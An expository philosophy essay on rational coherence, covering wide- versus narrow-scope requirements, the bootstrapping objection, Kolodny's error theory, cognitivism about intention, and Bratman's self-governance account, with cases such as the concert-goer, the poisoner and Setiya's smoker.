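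Broome agrees that the choice of scope does not affect who is fully rational, and he has a formal proof that is supposed to show this in general. Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, accepts the proof but argues that it tacitly excludes certain requirements. For example, rationality might require you not to intend something that you know will lead you to have an attitude rationality requires you not to have. Whether you satisfy that requirement depends on which particular attitudes rationality requires of you. The two forms differ on this, so replacing one with the other can change who counts as fully rational. Even the scope of state requirements may therefore sometimes matter, though not in simple cases like the poisoner's.

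Kolodny has a separate argument that at least some process requirements have narrow scope. He thinks that rationality can require you to (have attitude B if you have attitude A) only if you can escape incoherence both by reasoning from having A to forming B and by reasoning from lacking B to dropping A. But all reasoning starts from the content of some attitude. The concert-goer can reason from her plan to go and her belief that she must book to an intention to book. She cannot reason from the mere lack of that intention, because a lack has no content. She could reason from a *belief* that she lacks it, but that is a further attitude, which she may not have. So she cannot reason from the lack itself to giving up her plan, and the requirement fails Kolodny's test for wide scope.

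Way rejects Kolodny's test as too demanding. Under the test, a wide-scope requirement can forbid a combination only if you could rationally give up either part of it. Suppose you know that you ought to do something, but you do not intend to do it. You are incoherent, but because your belief is knowledge, there may be no rational way to give it up.

Way also thinks that a wide requirement can govern processes. It could require someone in an incoherent state to either form the missing intention or give up the attitude that calls for it, without specifying on what basis. Kolodny objects that this would let her resolve the incoherence however she liked. Way again answers that the rules about bases limit which ways of resolving it are rational. Rippon gives a similar answer about reasons, that you can have a reason to go to London without having a reason to crawl there.

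Timing creates a further problem for wide process requirements. Suppose that rationality requires the concert-goer to either not intend at noon to go to the concert or intend by one o'clock to book. If she did intend at noon to go, she cannot change that later, so she can satisfy the requirement only by intending to book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a requirement to intend the means then seems to detach after all. A requirement that also let her give up the end between noon and one would avoid this, but philosophers disagree about whether it would differ from a state requirement that applies at every moment. It is also unclear how much time she should have, since how quickly people can adjust their attitudes depends on their abilities and circumstances.

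Not everyone thinks there are process requirements. Schneider (2021) argues, against Fink, that state requirements can explain most cases where going through a rational process seems to earn a person credit. Where the process has not led to any new mental state, Schneider thinks the person deserves no extra credit. If this is right, Kolodny's argument for narrow scope concerns requirements that do not exist. But the lightning example suggests that it matters how people reach their attitudes. Way's rules about bases are meant to account for this and, like process requirements, they concern more than which attitudes a person has.

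### The case for narrow scope

The narrow form has some advantages. It identifies which attitude a person should form next, and it matches the usual direction of practical reasoning, from ends to means. It also explains why giving up an end feels like escaping a requirement rather than meeting it.

As Fink makes clear, the narrow form does not by itself imply that the poisoner has a reason to buy poison, so the obvious objection, that it allows him to bootstrap, depends on two claims. The first is that if he intends the murder and believes that he must intend to buy poison, rationality requires him to intend to buy it. The second is that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Someone who accepts the first claim can avoid bootstrapping by rejecting the second.

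Kolodny thinks that some process requirements are narrow-scope, and he concludes that there cannot always be a reason to do as rationality requires, since otherwise we could bootstrap reasons into existence. On this view, the poisoner's intention creates a rational requirement but not a reason. This may be no more mysterious than etiquette. Once you decide to shake hands with someone, convention requires you to offer your right hand. Nobody thinks that your decision has created a reason out of nothing, because we can still ask whether there is any reason to follow the convention.

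This seems a good answer to the bootstrapping objection. But Way thinks the narrow form is implausible even as a claim about rationality alone. If your intention is obviously crazy, forming a further intention to carry it out would be irrational too, so it is odd to say rationality requires it. And if you come to your senses and drop the crazy intention, you have not failed to do anything rationality required.

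Kolodny's supporters might reply that the requirement lapses when you drop the intention, so you haven't violated it. They might add that "rationality requires" is largely a philosopher's phrase, as Kolodny himself has said, and that our intuitions about it may be weak evidence. Both points have some force. But if the poisoner can become rational by giving up the murder, it is misleading to say that rationality requires him to intend to buy poison. "Requires" suggests that he has no other rational option.

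The narrow form can also produce conflicting requirements. Suppose the poisoner has an equally firm intention to stay within the law, and believes this means not buying poison. On the narrow form, rationality requires him to intend to buy it and also requires him to intend not to. On the wide form, he can satisfy every requirement by giving up one of his ends. Broome raised this kind of difficulty, and Kolodny has suggested a reply on behalf of narrow process requirements. A defender of the narrow form could say that the conflicting requirements correctly reflect the conflict between the poisoner's intentions. But the wide form also accounts for that conflict, and it gives him a way to resolve it.

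One might try to combine the attractions of both forms. *Shifting Scope* proposes a model of instrumental rationality with two aspects. The secondary aspect is a wide-scope requirement that applies even when a person has no reason to do what she intends. Way similarly concedes that perhaps rationality requires you to intend the means if your end and your belief about the means are both rational and you have no rational way to give up either. An example would be a doctor who knows that she must order a drug today to save a patient.

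It would not apply to the poisoner or the concert-goer, who can reasonably give up their ends. The wide form is enough to explain why they are incoherent. But the concert-goer could satisfy the wide form equally well by giving up the concert, so it does not explain why deciding to go should count in favour of going.

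## Whether there is any reason to be coherent

The wide-scope requirement avoids bootstrapping because it gives the concert-goer no reason to book a ticket. But she could ask why she should comply with it if all she gains is attitudes that fit together.

### Broome's test

Broome asks whether the requirements of rationality are *normative*. On his definition, a source's requirements are normative if, necessarily, whenever the source requires something of you, you have reason to do it. Catholicism's requirements are arguably not normative, since someone can accept that Catholicism requires people not to eat meat on Fridays while doubting that there is any reason to abstain. Morality's requirements do seem to be normative, because it is hard to see how morality could require an act that you had no reason to do.

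When Broome earlier wrote about what people *ought* to intend, he assumed that there is reason to be rational. By 2005 he was agnostic, because he knew of no convincing argument on either side.

Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguishes three claims about what follows when rationality requires something of you:

- Strong: you ought to do it, because rationality requires it.
- Medium: the fact that rationality requires it is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
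- Weak: there is some reason to do it, but the fact that rationality requires it may not be that reason.

Suppose having contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war. The strong claim implies that you ought to get rid of them anyway. The medium claim implies that you have a reason to get rid of them, but preventing the war presumably matters more. Broome thinks such conflicts would be rare, because morality and prudence seldom concern how a person's attitudes fit together.

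Broome rejects every argument he considers for even the weak claim. Yet he is inclined to believe the medium one, and Shackel reports that by 2013 he accepted it. Broome compares the case with morality. He thinks that when morality requires an act, that is surely a reason to do it, but philosophers have struggled to explain why, and rationality may be in the same position. The comparison shows that lacking an explanation for a claim does not refute it, but it would not persuade anyone who already doubted that coherence matters.

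### Kolodny's challenge

In his 2005 article "Why Be Rational?", Kolodny concludes that rationality is not normative. Way's survey article *The Normativity of Rationality* describes two answers that Kolodny considers to the question in his title.

One answer is that coherence helps people achieve other things they ought to achieve. It often does, but not always. Someone might intend to get a job, believe that he can get it only by assassinating his main rival, and so intend to assassinate him. He is means-end coherent, but his coherence need not lead to anything good. The other answer, like Korsgaard's, is that being coherent is part of being an agent, but the incoherent concert-goer is still an agent.

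Both answers seem more plausible as claims about the *disposition* to be coherent. Being generally coherent may help you over a lifetime, and a creature with no tendency towards coherence might not have intentions at all. Kolodny doubts even this. But a good reason to have a disposition need not be a reason to act on it every time. For example, you may have good reason to be in the habit of locking your front door, but no reason to lock it on the day you move out and leave the house empty for the builders. Raz and Broome both think it plausible that we have reason to be rational agents, but deny that this implies a reason to satisfy each requirement on each occasion.

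Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood suspect that Kolodny and Broome are looking for the wrong kind of answer. Hussain and Southwood draw on H. A. Prichard, who argued that philosophers cannot give an egoist reasons to be moral because those reasons are internal to morality, and the egoist does not appreciate them. Perhaps the reasons to be coherent are likewise internal to rationality.

The trouble with this comparison is that we can say what many moral reasons are, such as that you promised your friend a postcard or that the lunch in the office fridge belongs to somebody else. It is much less clear what reason we could give the concert-goer, apart from repeating that her attitudes do not fit together. Kolodny finds it outlandish to count such "psychic tidiness" as worth having for its own sake, alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

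If there is no reason to be coherent, we could still say that rationality requires it, but we would need to explain what such a requirement is. Derek Parfit separates rationality from reasons by making what is rational depend on beliefs that would give you reasons if they were true. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to jump. But this account doesn't explain the wide-scope requirement, which applies to everyone, whatever they believe, because many people have no belief that would, if true, give them a reason to be coherent.

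Broome instead treats rationality as one more source of requirements, like the law or convention. However, legal requirements depend on what legislators have done, and the requirements of rationality do not seem to depend on anything similar. Morality is a closer parallel, but a moral requirement arguably just consists in the weight of the moral reasons. So it remains unclear what it would mean for rationality to require something that we have no reason to do.

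### Incoherence as a sign of some other mistake

Kolodny instead denies that there are requirements of coherence. He agrees that something is wrong with incoherent people, but he thinks we misidentify what it is. His view is an error theory, which holds that a common way of thinking rests on a mistake. According to Kolodny, incoherence guarantees that a person has made some other mistake, such as believing something without enough evidence. Because incoherence always comes with such a mistake, we come to think that incoherence is itself the mistake.

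Contradictory beliefs are the simplest case. Kolodny holds that you have sufficient reason to believe something only if the evidence supports it more strongly than it supports the opposite. Suppose you believe both that the concert has sold out and that it has not. The evidence cannot favour each of these over the other, so you lack sufficient reason for at least one of them. That belief would be just as faulty if you held it alone, so the contradiction is not a further fault.

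In *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, Way calls this kind of view disjunctivism because it explains each kind of incoherence with an "either … or". If you are means-end incoherent, either you should not intend the end, you should not believe the means is necessary, or you should intend the means. If you are akratic, either you should not believe that you should act a certain way, or you should intend to act that way.

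Way thinks disjunctivism is probably right about akrasia. It follows if you can never be justified in believing that you should do something unless you really should. This is trivial if, as some philosophers hold, we are never justified in believing anything false. Others think that both what you should do and what you should believe depend on the information you have. Suppose you may take one of three envelopes. You know that the first contains £70, and that one of the other two contains £100 and the other nothing, but you don't know which. You should take the first, even though you know that another contains more. On this view, the same information determines both whether you should take the envelope and whether you may believe that you should. Way admits that you could still be justified in believing that you should do something you shouldn't, but he thinks this would be odd.

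Disjunctivism can account for the concert-goer's akrasia. If she is justified in believing that she should stay at home and prepare for Monday's meeting, she should not intend to go to the concert. But akrasia is only the first of the two failures Cullity described, and disjunctivism handles the second badly. Suppose another woman makes the same akratic decision and promptly books a ticket. Judged by the reasons for each attitude, she makes two mistakes, since she should not intend to go and should not intend to book, while the concert-goer makes only one. Disjunctivism therefore seems to imply that the concert-goer has gone less wrong, although she is the incoherent one.

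Kolodny also suggests that incoherence is special because you can tell from it that you have gone wrong somewhere. This does not help here, since both women can tell from their own judgement about the meeting that they have gone wrong.

### Grading, films and holidays

Inconsistent intentions are an even harder problem for Kolodny. Suppose you intend to finish your grading tonight and also intend to watch a film, but you rightly believe there isn't time for both. Each may be worth doing, so there may be no particular attitude you ought to give up.

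Kolodny answers that if you have sufficient evidence that you cannot do both things, you should not intend both. You may have sufficient reason for each intention and still have a conclusive reason not to combine them. Kolodny therefore admits that a combination of intentions can be faulty, but tries to derive the fault from general principles about evidence and reasons to intend, without appealing to a requirement of coherence.

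*The Normativity of Rationality* raises a difficulty for Kolodny's account involving mistaken beliefs. Suppose you have time to do two things, and you believe you don't only because you are too pessimistic. You intend to do both anyway. On Kolodny's account, the only thing wrong is your belief. But intending to do both despite that belief also seems wrong.

Some philosophers deny that inconsistent intentions are always irrational, because they think the player in Bratman's video game rationally intends to hit each target even though she knows she cannot hit both. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, proposes a rule that both sides could accept. Under this rule, if you intend one end and believe that *intending* a second would prevent you from achieving the first, rationality requires you not to intend the second.

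The player does not violate this rule, because she is not confident that intending to hit a target will make her hit it. But if one target were so easy that intending to hit it guaranteed success, she would sabotage her attempt on the other by forming that intention. Núñez points out that nobody has described a case in which a person has most reason to violate the rule, so even philosophers who see no value in coherence as such could agree that rational people comply with it. Someone planning both the grading and the film would usually violate it, because she would expect settling on the film to keep her from finishing the grading.

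Way thinks that means-end coherence creates a more general problem for disjunctivism. If you have conclusive reason to achieve an end, it is natural to say that you should take the necessary means, since reasons for ends transmit to means. If you don't intend the means, you are then failing to intend something you should. But people often have sufficient reason for each of several ends and conclusive reason for none. Bratman noticed that we are in this position whenever we choose between identical packets of cereal. It is also common in weightier choices, such as when someone may choose either law school or graduate school in philosophy without making a mistake, although the two careers are not equally good.

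Way's clearest example is a choice between taking a holiday next summer and giving the money to charity, where giving would be admirable but not obligatory. You may intend to take the holiday, and you correctly believe that you must book a ticket in order to go. But you are not required to book one, because you may give the money away instead. So your intention, your belief and your failure to intend to book are each unobjectionable when taken separately. Yet something has gone wrong if you still intend to take the holiday and do not intend to book.

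A disjunctivist could reply that the holiday became required once you decided on it. Deciding might have given you slightly more reason to take it, perhaps because there is value in being resolute, or because an intention is a first step towards an end and so leaves a little less to do. This extra reason has to be weak to avoid the bootstrapping objection, but a weak reason will not make the holiday required. If the holiday had been slightly cheaper from the start, you would still have been free to give the money to charity. Likewise, a small rise in lawyers' salaries would not oblige the student to choose law.

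The disjunctivist might instead adopt Brunero and Kolodny's view that intending an end strengthens your reasons for each step towards it, because it makes you more likely to take the other steps. Way finds this promising up to a point, but he imagines that you could make your donation by pressing a button that sends the money instantly and irrevocably. Since no further steps are needed, pressing the button would be fully effective whatever else you intend. Your plan to take a holiday therefore does not weaken the case for pressing it, and we still cannot conclude that you should book the ticket instead.

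### Rationality as responding to reasons

Kolodny treats coherence and responding to reasons as different things. Other philosophers think that being rational just is responding correctly to reasons. On their view, there is no puzzle about why we should be rational, because rationality never requires anything that the reasons do not support. Kiesewetter defends such a view in a 2017 book, also called *The Normativity of Rationality*, and so does Errol Lord in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018).

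Broome has a quick objection to the simplest version of this view, on which rationality consists in responding to the reasons you have. Suppose the fish on your plate contains salmonella, but nothing suggests that it does. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish, yet you can eat it without being irrational. One response is that rationality consists in responding to the reasons you *believe* you have. Broome knows of no quick objection to this revised view, but points out that it no longer guarantees a reason to be rational, since you may believe in reasons that do not exist.

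Kiesewetter and Lord avoid both difficulties by considering only real reasons that are available to a person. As Núñez describes such views, rationality requires you to respond correctly to the reasons you have, or those your evidence makes available. The salmonella is not one of these reasons, so eating the fish is not irrational.

Another way to save the connection would be to count attitudes themselves as reasons. If you believe that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it is raining, perhaps these two beliefs give you a conclusive reason to believe that the snow will melt. Broome objects that this assumes what we wanted to know. Extending the idea to intentions would also bring back bootstrapping, because the poisoner's end and his belief about the means would give him a reason to intend to buy poison.

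Broome suspects that the word "reason" makes the connection between rationality and reasons look closer than it is. In *Practical reason*, he traces two meanings of "practical reason" to an ambiguity in the noun "reason", which can refer to a mental faculty that includes our rationality or to a fact that counts in favour of something. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome takes Hume to have meant the faculty, and thinks he would have agreed that morality gives us a reason not to have that preference. This is a good warning against relying on the word, but Kiesewetter and Lord do not need to rely on it, because their view depends on whether incoherent people neglect reasons they have.

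The holiday example is therefore a difficulty for them too, because you can respond well to your reasons for each attitude and still be incoherent. Another of Kolodny's arguments might help. He holds that you should not intend an end if intending it makes you no more likely to achieve it, and that intending it makes you no more likely to achieve it if you do not intend the means you have good reason to think necessary. So if you do not intend to book, you should give up your intention to take the holiday.

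Kolodny's argument has the advantage of identifying a definite fault, but Way objects that it does so in too many cases. If a doctor must order a drug today to save her patient but has not formed the intention to order it, the argument implies that she should stop intending to save the patient, when she should obviously order the drug. Way calls this "reverse bootstrapping". If merely intending an end cannot make it true that you should intend the means, it is hard to believe that merely failing to intend the means can make it true that you should drop the end.

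Way prefers to locate the fault in the combination. When a ticket really is necessary, you should not intend to take the holiday without intending to book a ticket, and the reason is just that you cannot have the holiday without booking. He compares this to a case where you may take either of two drugs but have conclusive reason not to take both. You should not intend to take both, though either intention would be fine without the other. This is the most promising answer to Kolodny's question so far, because the reason it gives is a fact about the world rather than the coherence of your attitudes.

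The comparison with the drugs is inexact, however. Taking both drugs would harm you, which explains why you should not intend to take both. An idle intention to take a holiday may do no harm, and then it is less clear why needing a ticket should count against having it. Way's reason also exists only when the means really is necessary. To explain what is wrong with someone who falsely believes she needs a ticket, Way adds that rationality depends on what you would have reason to do if your beliefs were true. That seems sensible, but it means she may again be irrational without neglecting any actual reason.

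### Cognitivism

Cognitivists such as Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended the view that at least some requirements on intentions come from requirements on the beliefs that accompany them. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero explains how this is supposed to work and argues that it fails.

The usual starting point is the claim that if you intend to do something, you believe that you will do it. Inconsistent intentions then bring inconsistent beliefs with them, since someone who intends both to go to the concert and to stay at home believes that she will do both. Means-end incoherence takes a little more work. Suppose the concert-goer has these two beliefs:

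1. She will go to the concert.
2. She will go only if she intends to book a ticket.

It follows that she intends to book. If this matters to her, rationality requires her either to believe it or to give up one of the beliefs that imply it. If she gives up the first, she no longer intends to go, and if she gives up the second, she no longer thinks that she must intend to book, so either way she stops being means-end incoherent. But if she instead comes to believe that she intends to book, her belief might be false, and she would still have no intention to book. Setiya has tried to solve this problem, but Bratman and Brunero think that it remains.

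Cognitivism is attractive partly because it offers a way around a difficulty for the wide-scope requirement. *The Normativity of Rationality* describes Setiya's example of someone who intends to smoke, believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so, and is psychologically unable to give up either attitude. He can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he should be coherent, and should also do whatever is necessary for what he should do, then he should intend to buy cigarettes. The wide-scope requirement therefore seems to allow bootstrapping after all.

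Defenders of the wide-scope requirement have various replies. Patricia Greenspan denies that an intention could be impossible to give up, while Bratman restricts the requirement and Way restricts the principle about necessary means. A cognitivist needs none of these replies, because on the cognitivist view the smoker violates a requirement on what to *believe*. Reasons for belief do not transmit from ends to means, as reasons for acting may, so we can criticise his beliefs without concluding that he has any reason to buy cigarettes.

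Cognitivism also fits well with Kolodny's account of contradictory beliefs. If means-end incoherence is incoherence in belief, then perhaps it too shows that a person has believed something against the evidence. The holiday example would then be less of a problem, because the fault would be in what you believe about your summer, and it would not matter that the holiday and the donation are both permissible. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* takes the idea further and tries to reduce the whole faculty of practical reason to theoretical reason.

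### Intending without believing

All this depends on a close connection between intention and belief, which Bratman disputes. He imagines intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home. He knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride home without thinking, so he does not believe he will stop. Brunero adds the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch and has no idea whether he will manage it.

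Harman would say that the man intends only to *try* to lift the log. Brunero replies that this preserves the claim about belief but leaves the man's incoherence unexplained. Suppose the man believes he can lift the log only if he bends his knees, and he does not intend to bend them. He is clearly means-end incoherent. But he knows he can try to lift the log with straight knees, because he did so last time and failed. So if he intends only to try, he has not neglected a necessary means to anything he intends. Velleman's suggestion that "intend" has two senses, one for settled plans and one for mere goals, does not help either. Even if lifting the log is only the man's goal, he should still intend to bend his knees or give up the goal.

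Velleman argues that intentions could not serve their function without the belief that one will do what one intends. He asks why he should have to buy a ticket to Chicago if he often forgets his trips and does not know whether he will go. Brunero answers that Velleman doesn't have to, since he can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by giving up the trip. Velleman also thinks that people could not coordinate around an intention unless they assumed that it would succeed. But when a basketball player shoots, a teammate who gets into position for a rebound is coordinating with her intention while allowing for a miss.

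Velleman's last question is why our intentions should be consistent if we need not believe that we will carry them out. Brunero describes a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and each day takes four, chosen at random, to market. You know this, and you intend to buy apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches. Each is 80 per cent likely to be there, so you can consistently believe of each that you will probably buy it. Yet it is irrational to intend to buy all five when you know that only four will be there. The example suggests that intentions must be consistent even when the accompanying beliefs do not conflict, which is the opposite of what a cognitivist needs.

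A cognitivist could weaken the connection between intention and belief. Wallace requires only that you believe you *can* do what you intend. Brunero thinks even this is too much, since you can intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the shops are open. Bratman adds that this weaker belief would not explain why intentions must be consistent, because you can believe without contradiction both that you can go to the concert and that you can stay at home.

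Brunero therefore builds the best version of cognitivism he can from a weaker claim, that you cannot intend to do something if you believe you certainly won't do it. Suppose the concert-goer notices that she does not intend to book, and believes that she certainly won't go unless she intends to book. She should conclude that she certainly won't go, and once she believes that, she no longer intends to go. If she wrongly thinks that she already intends to book, her beliefs are consistent and the explanation does not apply. Brunero suggests that a cognitivist could accept that she is not irrational in that case, just as she would not be if she wrongly thought she didn't need a ticket.

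But he has a more serious objection to this version. When beliefs conflict, the evidence should determine which to revise. The concert-goer has strong evidence from introspection that she does not intend to book, and she has no reason to doubt that she needs a ticket. So she should nearly always conclude that she won't be going. The same reasoning would lead the doctor to conclude that her patient will not get the drug, when she could simply decide to order it. Means-end coherence does not favour giving up the end in this way, and if we feel any pull, it is towards taking the means.

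A cognitivist might answer that the concert-goer can change the evidence, since deciding to book would make it true that she intends to. That is correct, but her beliefs support only the conclusion that, as things stand, she is not going. Whether she should change this depends on whether the concert is worth going to, which is a question about reasons for action.

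## Bratman's appeal to self-governance

Bratman rejects cognitivism, but he also disagrees with Raz and Kolodny, who doubt that people have a reason to be coherent on each occasion. He still holds that an intention is not in itself a reason, but since 2009 he has argued that people normally have a reason to govern their own lives, and that this gives them a reason to keep their plans coherent and, within limits, to carry them out.

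### Why usefulness is not enough

Bratman originally defended the norms of planning on the grounds that they are useful to people with limited time and attention. But a norm that is useful in general may not be useful in every case. Millgram compares this problem to an old objection to rule utilitarianism. Suppose a policy of never lying has the best results overall, but you know that one particular lie would do good. If you care only about results and still refuse to lie, you seem to be worshipping the rule. Likewise, someone who keeps to a plan when she can see that dropping it would be better is a plan-worshipper.

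The concert-goer is an awkward case for the original defence because, by her own standards, she benefited from failing to book, which left her free to prepare for Monday's meeting. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman still thinks there are good pragmatic reasons to be a planner, but he says something more is needed to explain the force of the norms in a particular case.

In his 2019 review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Peter Stone questions whether anything more is needed. If someone says he intends to become a lawyer but has no intention of going to law school, we might ask whether he is joking. Stone thinks people form intentions to make their actions coherent, much as they make beds to sleep on, and that an intention that does this badly enough is not an intention at all. But a bad bed can still be a bed, and the concert-goer's intention seems more like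 a bad intention than a missing one. We would still need to know why she should correct it when doing so would not benefit her.

### Where a person stands

Bratman set out his new argument in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's idea of where a person stands. Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but wholeheartedly opposes his own craving. Although the addict is conflicted, he stands against the craving. On Bratman's view, people govern themselves when the attitudes that make up their standpoint guide what they think and do. This lets him explain self-governance without imagining a little person inside the head who is in control.

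The argument, which Brunero examines in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, has five steps:

1. A person governs herself in some matter only if there is a place where she stands on it.
2. If a planner intends an end but does not intend a means that she knows she must now intend, there is no clear place where she stands on that end. The same is true if she intends two things that she knows cannot both happen.
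3. So coherence is part of governing herself.
4. She has a reason to govern herself.
5. So she normally has a reason to be coherent in each particular case.

Bratman defends the second step by saying that the concert-goer's intention to go seems to make the concert part of her standpoint, while her failure to intend to book seems to exclude it. He thinks there is not yet a fact about where she stands on the concert.

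Bratman treats coherence as *part* of self-governance and not just a means to it. He can accept the point, made by Korsgaard's critics, that a person can miss one concert and still be an agent, because he claims only that the concert-goer is not governing herself in this one matter, however well she runs the rest of her life.

Another difficulty for any reason to be coherent is that people can become coherent by changing their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that reasons for belief seem to be of a different kind from reasons for intention. The value of governing herself is no evidence that the concert-goer can get in without a ticket. Bratman's formula, as Brunero quotes it, may avoid this problem because it describes a practical reason not to intend an end without intending the means. That reason applies to her intentions, not to her belief about the ticket.

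### Setiya's smoker

So far the argument does not reintroduce bootstrapping. The concert-goer has a reason not to combine intending to go with not intending to book, but she can comply by giving up the concert. She has no reason to book unless we accept Raz's disputed principle that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each.

Setiya's smoker cannot give up his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy a pack to do so, so he can become coherent only by intending to buy one. If he ought to be coherent, or merely has a reason to be, then it seems that he also ought, or has a reason, to intend to buy a pack, even though there may be no reason for him to smoke.

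Jackson and Pargetter deny that "ought" always passes to necessary means, and say that Professor Procrastinate ought to decline the review. One might use their view to block the argument, but Brunero answers that the argument needs only a weaker principle, about means that are both necessary and sufficient. Accepting the commission is not enough to get Procrastinate's review written, whereas intending to buy a pack is enough to make the smoker coherent. Saying that an attitude nobody could revise is not really an intention does not help much either, because the attitude would still end the smoker's deliberation and guide his actions, and he could still be coherent or incoherent in carrying it out.

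Bratman accepts both the transmission of reasons and the description of the smoker. He answers that you have a reason to govern yourself only where you can. He thinks something like a compulsion fixes the smoker's intention, so the smoker cannot govern himself in this matter. The smoker therefore has no reason of self-governance to be coherent, and no such reason transmits to buying cigarettes. On Brunero's reading, the smoker is still under a rational requirement. Bratman thus accepts that a person can sometimes be irrational without neglecting a reason, so he concludes only that people *normally* have a reason to be coherent.

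But an intention can be impossible to change even if it isn't compulsive. Brunero imagines someone who, unknown to you, stands ready to stop you if you ever try to give up your end. You never try. You think about how to achieve the end and form an intention to take the means, just as you would have if nobody had been watching. You seem to be governing yourself, so Bratman's condition is met. Yet taking the means is still your only way of being coherent, so his view again implies that you have the unwanted reason.

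Bratman might say that someone who never interferes should not affect your reasons. This is plausible, but it would mean restricting the principle that reasons transmit to necessary means, and Bratman's solution was attractive partly because it did not restrict that principle. The case is far-fetched, but so was Setiya's, which Bratman took seriously enough to restrict his conclusion.

### Incoherence without doubt, and doubt without incoherence

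Brunero's main objections concern the idea of having a place where one stands. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and believes that he must send round a draft before the faculty meeting, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to prepare one. He is furious with himself, because his values, policies and beliefs about what he ought to do all favour the changes. He is incoherent, but it is quite clear where he stands. Bratman reaches the opposite verdict only by looking at a small part of the person's psychology, and Brunero sees no justification for ignoring the rest.

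The same thought causes trouble in the concert-goer's case. Her considered judgement is that she should stay at home, so one could say that she stands against the concert and that her akratic intention does not reflect where she stands. Booking a ticket would make her plans coherent, but she would be carrying out a decision she thinks is wrong, which is hardly a good example of self-governance. Self-governance gives her a reason to drop the concert, but it is less clear that it gives her any reason to prefer carrying out a bad decision to bungling it.

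As a possible repair, Brunero suggests that governing yourself might also involve putting your stance into practice, which means-end incoherence prevents. That would explain what goes wrong in the graduate programme case, where the professor fails to act on a stance he endorses. It would not help with the case of the concert-goer, because she does not endorse her stance.

Brunero also argues that Bratman's account produces reasons where there are none. Sally is deciding whether to become an academic philosopher. She would find the work fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give far more to charities she cares about. She identifies with both concerns, and neither career seems better to her. She might choose philosophy and succeed at it but still have mixed feelings. If mixed feelings mean she has no clear place where she stands, then she has a reason of self-governance to become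 wholehearted. Brunero finds this implausible, since she is responding sensibly to good reasons on both sides.

Frankfurt would have accepted the result. He called ambivalence a disease of the will and thought it as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs, because it stops people from pursuing their goals effectively. Brunero grants that wholehearted people may be more effective but denies that rationality requires the most effective means. A professor who wants more graduate students in his classes is not irrational for declining to bribe them with good grades. Likewise, Sally can let her other values limit how single-mindedly she pursues philosophy.

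Kiesewetter makes a related objection, that people have no reason to settle where they stand on every possible action. Brunero defends Bratman on this point. You can govern yourself without a view on the best route from Bangor to Caribou if you are not going to drive in northern Maine, but Sally's career does matter to what she does.

Bratman could say that the reason to avoid ambivalence is slight and easily outweighed. But he needs the reason to avoid incoherence to be weighty, since violating a requirement of coherence always seems to be a definite failure. Brunero doubts that the same reason would be so much weaker in Sally's case. A better reply might be that where a planner stands depends on her plans, not her feelings. Once Sally has applied to graduate school, her plans are clear. But this narrow understanding of a standpoint led to the wrong verdict about the graduate programme.

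Brunero does not think we need a reason to be coherent. According to Lee's *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, he holds that an incoherent person always has at least one attitude that fails to achieve the aim built into attitudes of that kind, and that this is not a failure to respond to reasons. Lee objects that people can justifiably criticise such a person as irrational, even if she points out that she has no reason to be coherent.

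### Governing oneself over time

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't give anyone a reason to stick to a plan, because you can be coherent at every moment while changing your mind every hour. So in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), which he wrote for his 2018 collection, Bratman asks what else governing yourself over a longer period involves.

For self-governance over time, Bratman first requires that you govern yourself at each relevant time. Ulysses managed his future behaviour by having himself tied to the mast, but he was not governing himself while the Sirens sang. Bratman argues that meeting this requirement is not enough. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he regards the two values as impossible to compare. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to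 fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he may be governing himself each time. But Bratman calls such a change "shuffling", and thinks it makes the young man less self-governing over time because his later intention does not continue the earlier one.

Not every change of plan has this effect. A law student may switch from criminal law to tort law while still working towards her degree. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, keeping to criminal law would be stubborn.

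Bratman once argued for this view on the grounds that the function of intentions is to settle practical questions over time. He now finds that argument inconclusive, because their function may be to settle a question only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, and Sartre's young man never thought that.

Bratman's new argument compares a person who carries out a plan with people who act together. Suppose you decide in advance how to answer certain questions at an interview this evening, because you expect to be short of time. You expect that you will later intend to carry out this strategy, and you leave some details open. During the interview, you fill them in to fit what you decided earlier. People who share a project similarly rely on one another's intentions and adjust their plans to fit together. He says that you are, metaphorically, acting "together" with yourself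 at another time.

Your earlier and later selves can be compared to the generations who build a cathedral. Each generation can affect what later builders do, but not what earlier ones did. Bratman does not mean that the two selves strike a bargain, because the earlier one would not be around to respond if the later one broke it.

The comparison explains what shuffling disrupts, but not why anyone should avoid the disruption. People acting together can also decide to stop, and doing so need not be a mistake.

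### How much weight a plan gets

Bratman fills this gap with an *end*, something a person cares about for its own sake. He introduces it to explain willpower. Suppose that this morning you resolved to have only one glass of wine at tonight's party. At the party, you will think it better to drink more, though you would regret it afterwards. Keeping your resolution doesn't look like governing yourself over time, because you would be acting against your judgement at the party. Nor does breaking it, because you would lose the connection with your earlier plan.

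But suppose you also care about governing yourself over time. To use made-up numbers, your other concerns at the party might favour drinking more by 6 to 5, while this one adds 2 to the side of stopping. Stopping then wins by 7 to 6, so you can judge it the better choice, and you no longer act against your own judgement if you stop. If your other concerns had favoured drinking more by 9 to 5, drinking more would still have won by 9 to 7. Bratman accepts that other ends sometimes outweigh self-governance, and he describes his view as a modest plan conservatism.

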